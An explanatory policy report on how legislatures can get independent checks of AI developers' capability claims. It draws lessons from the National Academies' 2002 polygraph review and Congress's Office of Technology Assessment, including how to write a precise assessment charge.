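# How legislatures can obtain independent assessment of contested frontier AI capability claims

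## What makes a capability claim hard for legislators to judge

Independent assessment of AI capability claims means having someone outside an AI company check what the company says its models can or cannot do. Legislatures want such assessments because they write laws about systems they cannot examine themselves, and much of what they hear about those systems comes from the companies that sell them.

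*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, describes frontier models as the most capable foundation models at a given time. Foundation models are general-purpose models that take a great deal of data and computing power to build and can serve many uses, such as coding or scientific analysis. The set of frontier models changes quickly. The California report's examples for March 2025 included Google's Gemini 2.0 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet; by November 2026 Google was selling Gemini 4. Developers are the companies that build frontier models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A capability claim is a statement that a model can or cannot do a stated thing under stated conditions, and an assessor is anyone outside the developer who judges the claim.

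Whether a model can do a task can depend on how it is tested. A model may fail when a tester asks once in plain words, but succeed when the tester gives it software tools, many attempts and carefully written instructions. Legislators therefore learn little from a claim that a model can't do a task unless the claim includes the test conditions.

### Four kinds of claim

A claim that a model can do something dangerous is, at least in principle, the easiest to establish, because one well-documented success is enough. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stricter protections because the model had become more capable in areas relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Legislators still have to ask what the model succeeded at, since a model that can answer exam questions about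 pathogens may not be able to help a person make one.

It is harder to show that a model cannot do something than to show that it can, because a failed attempt may only mean that the tester didn't try hard enough. Also in 2025, OpenAI added precautions to GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent after it was unable to rule out that they could help someone create a biological weapon. OpenAI was describing the limits of its evidence, so a senator would have been wrong to conclude either that the models could do this or that they couldn't. Ruling out capabilities may also be getting harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming more difficult to measure as they grow.

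A claim that safeguards prevent a harm can be true even if the model is capable of causing it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for one version of Gemini 4, covers separately what the model could do in the wrong hands and how well the safeguards withstand attempts to get round them. The safeguards include training, checks while the model runs, and monitoring of customers' accounts after launch. Account monitoring is part of Google's service, so it would not cover a stolen copy of the model. The claims "our product will not help with this" and "our model cannot help with this" therefore need different evidence, and a witness at a hearing can switch from one to the other without anybody noticing.

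No test run today can settle a claim that a model will soon be able to do something. The best a developer can do is to state the forecast so that people can check it later, and Anthropic has come fairly close. In the securities filing for its share offering, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the threshold's two parts:

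- Anthropic observes, or expects, overall capabilities to be advancing at double the highest rate that progress had kept up while AI still played only a small part in AI research.
- The automation of research is a plausible cause of this, as opposed to growth in computing power or other inputs.

That names a quantity, a baseline and a cause, which is more than most forecasts do, but people still disagreed about it within the week. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, read METR's published findings and concluded that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold already. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz summarises those findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), reporting that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Because the threshold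 of two falls within that range, Anthropic could have crossed it, be close to it or still be short of it, even if METR's baseline period is the one that Anthropic's definition calls for.

### Which way to correct

Developers have reasons both to overstate and to understate what their models can do, so legislators cannot correct for a developer's interest in a claim simply by discounting it.

Developers gain from making their models sound powerful. In October 2026 Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost half a trillion dollars of market value in one day after investors balked at its plan to spend $205 billion on AI that year, as Morris recounts in *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها* (2026), a Financial Times interview that the newspaper Al Bayan carried in Arabic. A company spending that much needs investors to believe that its models are improving fast. Claims that a model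 is dangerous can persuade them as well as claims that it is useful. The ability to break into computer networks is also impressive engineering, and a warning about it earns headlines that an advertisement would not. Warnings may also lead to rules that burden smaller rivals, because large developers can more easily absorb the cost of testing and paperwork.

Developers also benefit when their models seem harmless. Finding a dangerous capability can oblige a developer to add protections, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, and it gives legislators a reason to regulate. Google would find it awkward to report an alarming result while Congress was considering bills on that subject.

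Politicians who distrust AI developers' claims can still disagree about whether those claims overstate or understate the danger, as they did in the United States in September 2026. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said the industry's warnings about AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that developers could regulate themselves. President Trump called the danger a "hoax". Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that in the same week Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess AI systems, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". The senators feared that companies checking themselves would miss or play down real dangers.

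Lawyers have a rule of thumb for this sort of witness, which is to give extra weight to admissions against interest. It doesn't help much with developers, because an admission that a model is dangerous costs the company something with regulators and may earn it something with investors, and an outsider can't tell which effect was larger. (The fear of liability for misstatements probably makes a securities filing more careful than an interview. It also encourages phrases like "may imminently".)

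A developer with no motive to mislead can also be wrong. Bommasani and colleagues write that AI lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. METR's researchers, who were given unusually deep access to Anthropic, found that much of the evidence there had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were just as unsure how to interpret it.

### Two statements from Google DeepMind

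Two statements from the autumn of 2026 illustrate the difficulty for legislators. In October, Google DeepMind reported in the Argon safety report that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, though some components of the work were becoming automated, with humans still involved. On November 29, its new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI systems' help in building their successors as a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

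Both can be true. Suppose a new model takes 100 days of work, 20 of which are spent writing and debugging code, and AI makes the coding five times as fast. The coding then takes 4 days and the whole project takes 84. Measured from end to end, this is a speed-up of about a fifth, which could easily be hidden by the ordinary variation between models. But the programmers' manager sees a fivefold change and, if little else about the work changed that year, can fairly call it a major reason the model came out sooner.

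Google DeepMind made a similar distinction in October, reporting one finding on the whole process and another on its components. The dates also differ, since the safety report concerned Argon, whereas Kavukcuoglu was speaking after the launch of a further version, Neon, in November.

This leaves some uncertainty. Morris reports that in the same interview Kavukcuoglu also credited investments and bets made six or seven months earlier, and gave no figure for how much each factor had contributed. Faster AI research is also a risk to assess in a safety report, but good news in an interview about regaining the lead. Each statement leaned toward what its setting rewarded, though that doesn't make either of them false.

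Outside experts split along similar lines. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. It describes some observers who see AI's growing part in research as evidence that full automation is on the way, and others who see a mundane extension of existing software tools. To get further, a legislator would have to ask a narrower question, such as how much longer Gemini 4 would have taken with the same staff and computing power but without AI help, and Google holds the relevant data.

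### What legislators have to go on

Most committees start from the developers' own reports. These can be substantial (the Argon report is more than ninety pages long), but the developer decides what goes into them. Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry, with too little public information on matters such as testing before release. Hearings let members question executives in public, usually for five minutes at a time. A good questioner can expose a vague claim that way, but she cannot rerun the test.

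Lobbyists and company briefings supply much of the rest. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying in 2025, while Google spent $16.5 million and Meta $26 million, though not all of this was on AI. The article argues that company-sponsored briefings fill the gap where Congress lacks technical knowledge. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute thinks legislators need a broker who can help them understand "what they're not being told".

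Kosar points out that civil servants play a larger role in developing policy in parliamentary systems, whereas Congress has to write the laws itself. A committee could ask an executive agency to assess a capability claim, but the agency answers to a president who may already have taken a position. Hawley said in September 2026 that the administration was already doing some informal testing of advanced AI, which he welcomed and wanted to formalise. But the president had just called the danger a hoax.

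That leaves the legislature's own staff. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s. Its closest substitute is a team at the Government Accountability Office, its audit agency, that covers all of science and technology, including AI. The team started in 2019 and has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kosar calls it "better than nothing" but not a one-for-one replacement for the old office. Members' offices appear to have even less expertise. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says technical talent is scarce, especially on the right, and describes staff who come to him knowing only that their boss wants to do something on AI. Congress cannot match the salaries at Google or Nvidia.

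Fellowships partly fill the shortage of expertise. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places people in Congress and federal agencies. Critics object that such programs too often have links to the technology industry. Kosar thinks they are broadly good, but asks why Congress doesn't hire the people itself. Some other countries have kept more expertise in government. Germany retained its parliamentary technology-assessment office, which published a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT launched. Britain exempted its AI Security Institute from the usual civil service pay limits so that it could recruit. Demand for expertise keeps growing. When Transformer counted, legislators in 48 American states had introduced 1,346 AI bills so far in 2026.

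### Independence, expertise and speed

If staff cannot judge a claim themselves, they need an assessor who can. Nearly everyone who offers to do this describes their work as independent, and staff can use four questions to check whether it is.

A developer that chooses its own assessor can pick one whose methods it already likes. An assessor paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient if they hope for another contract. An assessor who sees only the evidence the developer provides can be misled even if they are careful. If the developer can withhold or cut findings, they may never reach the legislature.

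An assessment can fail one of these tests and still be useful. Google commissioned Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which therefore fails the test of payment, but Epoch AI still reported that the model showed limited creativity and sometimes struggled with citations. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a harder case than a mathematics evaluation, where the stakes are low. Anthropic gave METR deep access but kept the right to redact anything not already public. It then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions, say whether its findings depended on them, and freely share its broadest conclusions about risk. Anthropic's reason may well be sound, but a legislator reading the published version has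 METR's conclusions without most of the grounds for them, and must decide how far to trust METR.

A legislature also needs an assessor with expertise, which is hard to combine with independence because many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies with the most at stake. Hammond gives the example of Nvidia, which has plenty of people who know about chips but also has a commercial interest in the rules on selling them. Someone hired from outside the industry avoids this conflict but may be unable to get a model to perform at its best, in which case the test will make the model look safer than it is.

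The other difficulty is speed. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 within a few months, so an assessment of any one of them that took a year would probably describe a superseded product. Legislators also face deadlines of their own. In September 2026, the House was about to leave for a six-week recess that would last until after the election, while several AI bills were pending and the senators had asked for a vote in their letter.

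## Writing the question: the National Academies' polygraph review

Once a legislature has found an assessor, someone has to write the charge, which is the question the assessor must answer and the terms that go with it. The US Congress's request for a scientific review of the polygraph, or lie detector, shows how much the wording matters.

A polygraph records a person's breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while they answer yes-or-no questions, and examiners take an unusually strong reaction as a sign of lying. By the late 1990s several federal agencies relied on it. Practitioners were sure it worked, but many scientists were not, and members of Congress had no way to test it themselves.

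### From a spy scare to a contract

In 1998 American officials came across intelligence suggesting that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets from Department of Energy laboratories. They suspected Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American who worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, they indicted him on 59 counts of mishandling classified information, and he pleaded guilty to one.

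The department started screening employees by polygraph in March 1999, long before the case ended. Screening means testing people when there is no particular incident to ask them about. The department began with about 800 people and in August proposed raising the number to 3,000. That autumn Congress required screening by law and extended it to about 13,000. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson announced in December that testing 800 would be enough, but Congress enlarged the programme again the next year. By 2003 officials said the rules could cover more than 20,000.

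In October 1999, Senator Jeff Bingaman of New Mexico started an amendment asking the National Academy of Sciences to examine the polygraph's scientific validity, as he recalled at a hearing four years later (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *DOE Polygraph Program*, 2003). Congress's own Office of Technology Assessment had studied a similar question in *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983). The Academy is a private society of scientists whose congressional charter obliges it to advise the government. The National Research Council, which it runs jointly with its sister academies, carries out the studies.

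The Department of Energy, whose programme was under review, signed the contract in November 2000, thirteen months after the request, and paid for the work. AntiPolygraph.org, a website that campaigns against polygraph testing, gives the price as $860,000 in its *National Academy of Sciences Polygraph Review*.

### How the Academies ran the study

A standard Academies study begins when the National Research Council's governing board approves the project. The Council then appoints a committee. Its stated rule is that members must have the right competences and the committee as a whole must have an appropriate balance. The preface to the Council's 2003 report, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, describes one such committee. The chair was Stephen Fienberg, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, and the other thirteen members included psychologists, biostatisticians, a law professor and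 a radiologist. None of them had done research on the polygraph.

The Council appointed people who knew how to evaluate diagnostic tests and had them learn about the polygraph, which was one way around the shortage of people who are both expert and disinterested. One member, the psychologist John Cacioppo, resigned in May 2002 to pursue research that had grown out of the committee's work.

The members spent 19 months on the study. They visited the polygraph programmes at the Department of Energy, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the CIA, and heard from supporters and opponents of the test, including Bingaman and a representative of AntiPolygraph.org. Seventeen outside reviewers then read a draft. Their comments remain confidential, nobody asked them to endorse the conclusions, and they did not see the final version. Two further scientists checked that the committee had considered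 every comment. The Academies released the findings in October 2002, three years after Bingaman's request. (They also have faster products for urgent questions.)

The study does well on two of the four tests of independence because the Academies chose the assessors and controlled publication. It fails the payment test because the department funded it, though nothing in the committee's conclusions suggests that the money softened them.

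The committee's limited access to evidence was a more serious weakness. The polygraph records of known spies were classified. The committee received no classified research on countermeasures, the tricks people use to beat the test, and could not tell whether any existed. The National Research Council recorded that some manufacturers ignored requests for technical details, even after the committee offered to sign binding secrecy agreements, and that some developers of scoring software refused to share their methods. The committee therefore relied mainly on publicly available studies.

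### The wording of the charge

The contract's work plan called for a review of research on the polygraph's validity and reliability, "in particular for personnel security screening". A reliable test gives consistent results, and a valid one measures what it is supposed to measure. The plan also covered the effects of medication, lost sleep and illness. The committee was to compare the polygraph with other techniques, such as the analysis of facial expressions or vocal stress, but not to assess those techniques independently or the polygraph's use in combination with them. The plan also called for recommendations on using the polygraph for personnel security.

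The words about screening mattered most, because nearly all the research concerned specific incidents such as thefts, where the polygraph does fairly well. If the charge had asked only whether polygraphs can detect lies, the committee could have answered that they do so "at rates well above chance", as it did conclude about specific incidents. The department could then have cited that answer to defend its screening programme, even though it did not apply to screening.

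The committee turned the charge into three questions that it could answer from the research:

- How closely do polygraph results match actual deception?
- Does the match vary with the setting, the method of questioning or the people tested?
- Is the research good enough, and general enough, to support policy decisions, especially about security screening?

A legislature can easily forget to ask the last question. An assessor asked only for the best estimate will usually give one, even if the evidence is too weak to justify acting on it.

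### What the research could support

The committee found 194 separate studies that compared polygraph results with the truth. It wanted studies that others could repeat, that established the truth without relying on the polygraph, and that included both guilty and innocent people. It also wanted the people scoring the charts not to know who was guilty. Only 57 of the 194 met minimum standards and had usable figures. They covered 3,681 examinations, 3,099 of them in laboratories.

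Even these 57 studies were mostly poor. Committee members graded each one from 1 (best) to 5. The National Research Council reported that only 18 per cent averaged 2 or better for the soundness of their methods, and 9 per cent for relevance to real polygraph testing.

The committee measured accuracy with an index on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. The index can be read as the probability that a randomly chosen liar produces a more suspicious chart than a randomly chosen truthful person. The median score was 0.86 in laboratory studies and 0.89 in field studies. These scores are not percentages of correct results, which also depend on how suspicious a chart must look before the examiner fails someone and on how many of the people tested are lying. Results varied widely even among studies in which about 10 per cent of truthful people failed, with the share of liars caught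 ranging from 43 to 100 per cent.

The committee thought that both medians were probably too high. Field researchers often relied on confessions to establish who was guilty. Suppose a guilty suspect passes the test. The police look elsewhere, nobody confesses, and the case never enters the study, so one of the polygraph's failures disappears from the statistics. A Defense Department study of a screening test had another flaw. When examiners wrongly failed an innocent person, they could look for an explanation and drop that person from the results, but nobody searched for reasons to drop the correct catches. (Anyone who reads AI evaluations should watch for the same thing, since a tester who rechecks only the surprising failures will also push the score in one direction.)

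The committee had three reasons for not applying these results to screening. An examiner investigating an incident can ask whether someone took a particular file home yesterday, but a screening examiner has to ask broader questions, such as whether the person has ever revealed classified information. The usual method compares a person's reactions to such questions with their reactions to questions about ordinary misdeeds. When both kinds of question are vague, the contrast between them probably shrinks.

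People being screened may also be unsure what the truthful answer is. Someone who once went to the bathroom without turning on a classified computer's secure screen saver might wonder whether that counts. And about half of the people in a typical specific-incident study were guilty, whereas hardly any laboratory employees are spies.

There was almost no direct evidence about polygraph screening. In the only study of a real screening programme, 769 applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport were asked about convictions, bankruptcies and recent marijuana use. The study did not meet the committee's minimum standards, and even if it had, it would have shown little about catching spies. The committee's view that the polygraph is less accurate in screening than in investigations is plausible but based on little data. Its main argument against screening does not depend on that view.

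### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council committee assumed that the polygraph had an accuracy index of 0.90, which was higher than it thought screening could achieve. It then considered a hypothetical test of 10,000 employees, ten of whom were spies. Examiners can choose how readily to fail people, so the committee worked out the results for two settings. The last column here is calculated from the committee's figures.

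| Setting | Spies caught | Spies missed | Loyal employees flagged | Share of flagged people who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive: aims to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8 of 1,606, or 0.5% |
| Strict: aims to avoid false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 | 2 of 41, or 4.9% |

At the sensitive setting, investigators would have to look into about 200 people for every spy they found. At the strict setting, they would investigate far fewer people, but eight of the ten spies would pass.

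The strict setting also shows why the percentage of correct results can mislead. It classifies more than 99.5 per cent of the employees correctly, but a machine that passed everyone without measuring anything would be right 99.9 per cent of the time.

The reason is the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is in the group being tested. Let *b* be the base rate, *s* the share of spies the test catches and *f* the share of loyal people it wrongly flags. Then:

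share of flagged people who are spies = (*b* × *s*) ÷ (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

At the sensitive setting, the test flags 80 per cent of guilty people (*s* = 0.8) and about 16 per cent of innocent people (*f* ≈ 0.16). If half the people tested are guilty, as in a typical study of specific incidents, 83 per cent of those flagged are guilty. If a fifth are guilty, 56 per cent of those flagged are. If the same test is used to find one spy in a thousand people, only 0.5 per cent of those flagged are spies.

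Nobody knows how many spies work at the laboratories, but the conclusion does not depend on the exact number. Even with ten times as many spies as the committee assumed, fewer than one in twenty of the people flagged at the sensitive setting would be spies. With the number the committee assumed, half of those flagged would be spies only if the test still caught eight spies but flagged eight loyal employees instead of 1,598. No plausible improvement to the polygraph would achieve that. A legislator could therefore have accepted the supporters' accuracy figure and still rejected mass screening, without deciding which psychologists to believe.

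Doctors sometimes screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests, but in those cases either the test is much more accurate than the polygraph or they can follow a positive result with a better test. The committee found no such follow-up test for lying.

*The politics of deceptive borders* (2019), a study of the automated lie detector iBorderCtrl, cites the committee's argument that screening a population for something rare produces many false alarms. The argument also applies to some claims about AI safeguards. Suppose a developer monitors ten million users, 100 of whom want help making a weapon. Its monitor catches 80 per cent of those 100 and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users. It will flag about 10,080 people, of whom 80 want help making a weapon. The developer could truthfully advertise both rates, but a legislator would also need to ask how many people the monitor flags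 and what the developer's staff do about them.

### How the department responded

The National Academies announced the committee's answer in a 2002 news release titled *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening*. Congress had already passed a law in December 2001, while the committee was still working, that required the department to design a new polygraph programme. The law, shaped by Bingaman and his fellow New Mexico senator Pete Domenici, required the department to take the committee's results into account and propose a rule within six months of their publication. Congress's earlier orders to screen employees would lapse once the new programme was running.

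On 14 April 2003 the department proposed keeping its existing programme. Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham cited the war in Iraq and the threat of terrorism. He also argued that the department was already following the committee's advice, because it used a failed polygraph only as a reason to investigate further and never as the sole basis for action against an employee. Both senators objected. In *Department of Energy Polygraph Policy*, his written testimony for the September hearing, Fienberg (2003) wrote that the department was doing "more for the appearance of security than for the reality".

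By the hearing on 4 September, the department had changed its position. Deputy Secretary Kyle McSlarrow said he would recommend cutting mandatory screening from potentially more than 20,000 people to about 4,500, with random tests for a small share of another 6,000. Under his plan, nobody would lose access to secrets because of a polygraph result alone. He said the committee's work had changed his mind, though probably not as much as its members would have liked. Bingaman thought the plan was an improvement, but "not where the logic would lead us". Testing fewer people reduces the number of false alarms, but the proportion of false alarms among the people flagged stays about the same.

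McSlarrow replied that the department flagged a far smaller share of employees than the 16 per cent in the committee's example, though he would give the figure only in a closed session. But a polygraph programme that flags very few people also lets most spies pass, as the committee had warned.

Fienberg's own figures also needed questioning. He wrote that a person who failed the department's test had more than a 99 per cent chance of being truthful, and that a spy was far more likely to pass than to fail. Neither setting in the committee's table gives both results. Most spies fail at the sensitive setting, and only about 95 per cent of those who fail at the strict setting are truthful. Both statements can be true at the strict setting if spies are rarer than about one in 5,000. Fienberg said he was using the department's own expected rates, so he may well have been right, but a senator with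 only the table could not have checked.

The larger disagreement was about evidence the committee had not seen. McSlarrow had read classified summaries from other agencies, and he described employees who admitted during polygraph examinations to passing secrets to foreign intelligence services. Fienberg answered that the committee had heard many such stories but had never received written documentation that would let it assess them. The committee did not doubt that the admissions happened, but it argued that people may confess because they believe the machine works or because the examiner is skilled, and that neither would make a trained spy confess if he knew the polygraph's limits.

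Some admissions are also false. Fienberg told the senators about a screening programme at the Oak Ridge nuclear site in the 1940s, where nine people admitted during polygraph tests to stealing material. A closer review found that nothing had been stolen. The Atomic Energy Commission ended the programme in 1953, after a panel of scientists friendly to the polygraph reported major problems with it.

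McSlarrow also defended screening as a deterrent. Bingaman asked whether there was scientific evidence for this, and McSlarrow said he did not think so. The committee had said that screening probably had some value in deterring spies and prompting admissions because people believe it works, though its members disagreed about how much. The committee's charge was to assess validity, but the department was now defending the programme's usefulness. Both matter, but the committee had gathered far more evidence on validity.

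The department published another proposal in January 2005 and a final rule in the autumn of 2006. From that October, it screened people only for a specific cause, such as signs of undeclared contact with a foreign power or an assignment to an agency that required the test, though it kept some random testing. The department expected to test between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2006 and 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service.

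### What the duty to respond achieved

The duty to take the findings into account made the department reply in public, by a deadline, on the subject the committee had studied. This gave the senators a decision to criticise and a reason to hold a hearing. The promised repeal also mattered, because although the department had started the screening itself, Congress made it compulsory later in 1999, and the department could not have abandoned it until that requirement was lifted.

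The duty did not require the department to accept the findings, or to say which of them it disputed and on what evidence. Abraham could acknowledge the committee's work and keep the programme unchanged, apparently without breaking the law. Between April and September, the public commented, McSlarrow consulted the laboratories' directors, and two senators who had followed the subject for years scheduled a hearing. It is hard to say how much each contributed to the department's new position, but Domenici received it only the night before the hearing, which suggests that the date helped. The last step took three more years, so the process ended seven years after Bingaman's request.

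A stronger duty would have required the secretary to answer each main finding in writing and to show the committee, under security clearance, any secret evidence he relied on. The policy might still have been the same, but it would have been harder to overrule the assessors with evidence they had never been allowed to examine.

### What a charge should contain

The charge for the polygraph review was strong mainly because it named the task to be assessed. A charge about an AI model needs to be as precise. "Biosecurity" covers answering exam questions, planning an experiment and growing a virus, and a model's result on one may not carry over to the others, just as polygraph results from mock thefts did not carry over to detecting spies.

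The charge should also specify the user. The committee's findings applied to people who had not been trained to beat the polygraph, but the department was worried about professional spies. Similarly, an AI model that greatly helps a student may add nothing to what an experienced virologist can already do. A model may also help the virologist but not the student, who may not know which of its suggestions to trust.

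The department most needed to know how many spies the polygraph would catch that background checks and financial records would miss. The charge did not include this question, and Abraham and McSlarrow could present the polygraph as one tool among many without anyone knowing what it added. The equivalent for an AI model is uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with the model than with the other tools they have. Researchers can test this by giving the model to some people and not to others.

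The threshold is the hardest part, and legislators should set it themselves. The committee called the choice between missed spies and false accusations "unacceptable", which is a judgment about values as well as science, and McSlarrow could reply that he accepted that choice for top-secret information. If Congress had said beforehand how many loyal employees it would put under suspicion to find one spy, the committee could have reported whether the polygraph met that standard.

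A charge should also state in advance what evidence would count against the claim. Supporters of the polygraph could treat each confession as a success and each spy who passed as a reason for better training. Likewise, people who think a model is dangerous can respond to any reassuring test by saying the testers should have tried harder, and people who think it is safe can call any alarming result artificial. Both objections are sometimes right, but they are much easier to judge fairly if everyone agrees on the test before seeing the result.

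### Rewriting a claim about biosecurity

Suppose a witness tells a committee that "this model is dangerous for biosecurity". No assessor could test that as it stands, because the witness has not said who would do what with the model, or how much help would count as dangerous. A committee that was deciding whether to restrict the model's sale could write this instead:

> Find out whether Model X, in the version on sale on 1 March, makes people with a biology degree but no research experience more likely to complete a set of laboratory tasks within eight weeks. Biosecurity specialists with no ties to the developer will choose the tasks, which must use harmless organisms and stand in for the hardest steps in producing a dangerous pathogen. Compare these people with a similar group who have the internet and the AI models already on sale. Test Model X with its normal safeguards and, in a separate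 group, with the safeguards switched off. If the 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase in the share of people who finish lies wholly above ten percentage points, report that the evidence supports the claim. If it lies wholly below, report that the evidence counts against it. Otherwise, report that the trial did not settle the question. State what evidence the developer withheld, what the testers did to get the model's best performance, and how far the results are likely to apply to real pathogens.

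A confidence interval is, roughly, the range of increases that fit the data. Ten points is only an example, and the figure the committee chooses will affect the cost. If about a fifth of the people in each group finish, a trial with 25 people per group gives an interval of about 22 points on either side of its estimate, which is usually too wide to settle the question. Narrowing it to ten points on either side takes about 125 people per group. A committee that can't pay for a trial of that size should ask a more modest question.

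The comparison with models already on sale suits a decision about one product, but five models in a row could each add eight points to the one before and pass, even though together they had added forty. A committee considering a law for the whole industry should compare the model with the internet alone.

Testing with and without safeguards gives separate answers about the product on sale and about the model itself, which a thief could copy.

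The charge leaves out how many people would try to make a weapon. This base rate affects the danger to the public as much as the model's ability does, but experts in testing AI have no special knowledge of it. The committee should ask the intelligence agencies that question and combine the two answers itself.

A precise charge can also be too narrow. An assessor who answered this one perfectly might find no uplift for biology graduates and miss a large one for trained virologists, and the developer could then announce that independent experts had cleared its model. The committee can reduce that risk by adding a second group of users, or by requiring the assessor to list on the first page what they did not test. It should also be careful about who helps draft the charge. Developers know their models well enough to improve it, but they could also use that knowledge to steer it toward a question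 they expect to pass.

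## An assessment office inside the legislature: OTA and its successors

The National Academies reviewed the polygraph for Congress as an outside body. Congress also had its own assessors at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972 and closed in 1995.

The complaint that led to OTA was close to the one legislators now make about AI developers. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett objected that committees relied for expert advice on "the very scientists who will spend the money" if Congress approved a programme. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), Congress told OTA to give early warning of the good and bad effects of new technology, and the office produced about 750 publications before its funding ended.

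### How the office worked

A board of twelve legislators, three from each party in each chamber, governed OTA. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate with each new Congress. The board appointed the director for up to six years. It could subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote, and federal agencies had to give OTA the information it asked for.

OTA could start a full assessment only at the request of a committee chair, the board, or the director after consulting the board. A chair could make a request on behalf of the committee's senior minority member. Other legislators could get only briefings and shorter papers.

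Warner (1984), in *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*, described the next steps. He wrote for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and was hostile to OTA's defence work, but his account of its procedures is detailed and fairly complimentary. Aides to the board's members settled most disagreements about a proposed study in advance, so board meetings averaged less than an hour. A small team of OTA staff then ran the study and contracted out large parts of it. An advisory panel of 12 to 20 people from industry, science, labour and consumer groups usually met three times to criticise the work, and as many as 75 to 100 outsiders might read the draft. The team decided which criticisms to accept, but it had to list the main criticisms and its answers in a memo to the director and the board. The board took about two weeks to approve the report.

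A finished report ran to 200 or 300 pages, took one to two years and cost $500,000 on average. OTA completed 15 to 20 a year. Congress capped OTA's permanent staff at 143 for the office's last decade, though OTA also relied heavily on contractors. Its budget peaked at $21.3 million in 1995, or about $33 million in 2019 prices.

OTA set out policy options and the likely consequences of each, without telling Congress which to choose. Members of an advisory panel could therefore disagree about policy and still help with the same report. Jon Peha of Carnegie Mellon University has argued that this approach suits legislators better than the National Academies' consensus recommendations, because many legislators want to know the pros and cons and make up their own minds.

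OTA looks strong on paper by the four tests of independence. Legislators from both parties chose the assessors, Congress paid them, and the law gave them a way to obtain evidence. They could usually publish their findings, except for national secrets and some other protected information. However, the act forbade OTA to run laboratories or test facilities, a restriction that would matter a good deal for AI. Its staff worked from documents, visits and interviews, and had to hire someone else if they wanted a test.

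That did not hinder OTA when the research already existed. In 1983, after the Reagan administration had proposed wider use of the polygraph, OTA reviewed the published studies for a House committee. It found some evidence that the polygraph worked in criminal investigations, but very little evidence about its use in screening employees. The National Academies drew the same distinction nineteen years later.

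### Judging a missile shield that nobody had built

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which most people called Star Wars. Its most ambitious schemes used lasers or particle beams to destroy Soviet missiles in the first minutes of flight. OTA expected Congress to ask about this and commissioned a background paper from Ashton Carter, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had once worked for the office. (He later became President Obama's Secretary of Defense.)

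Carter (1984), in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, had no weapon to examine. He called the proposed space-based defences "only paper concepts" and looked for features that any version would share. Every version had to hit a missile while its engines were still burning, before it released its warheads and decoys. The American MX burned for three minutes, reaching 200 kilometres, and the Soviet SS-18 burned for five minutes, reaching 300–400 kilometres. But studies for the Defense Department had shown that a missile about the size of the MX could finish burning in less than a minute, at 80–90 kilometres, if it carried a quarter less payload. The Soviet Union could build such missiles whichever laser the United States chose. The defence would then have under a third of the time to hit them, and they would spend that time inside the atmosphere, where some of the beams could not reach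 them.

Carter concluded that the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defence was "so remote that it should not serve as the basis" of national policy. He left open whether a weaker defence would be worth having. He also noted that the administration had not said how good a defence it wanted, so there was no technical standard for measuring progress. Terms of reference that set a threshold for the assessment would have provided that standard.

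The paper reached the public quickly because it bypassed most of OTA's safeguards. Background papers did not need the board's approval. The contract cost $29,700, which was $300 less than the director could spend without permission. Two members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the Republican Larry Pressler and the Democrat Paul Tsongas, wanted the paper for a hearing. According to Warner, OTA sent it to the board on 23 April 1984, Pressler released it on 24 April, and OTA's director, John Gibbons, read large sections of it to the committee on 25 April. Commentators soon cited the paper, which was one consultant's work, as the conclusion of Congress's own experts.

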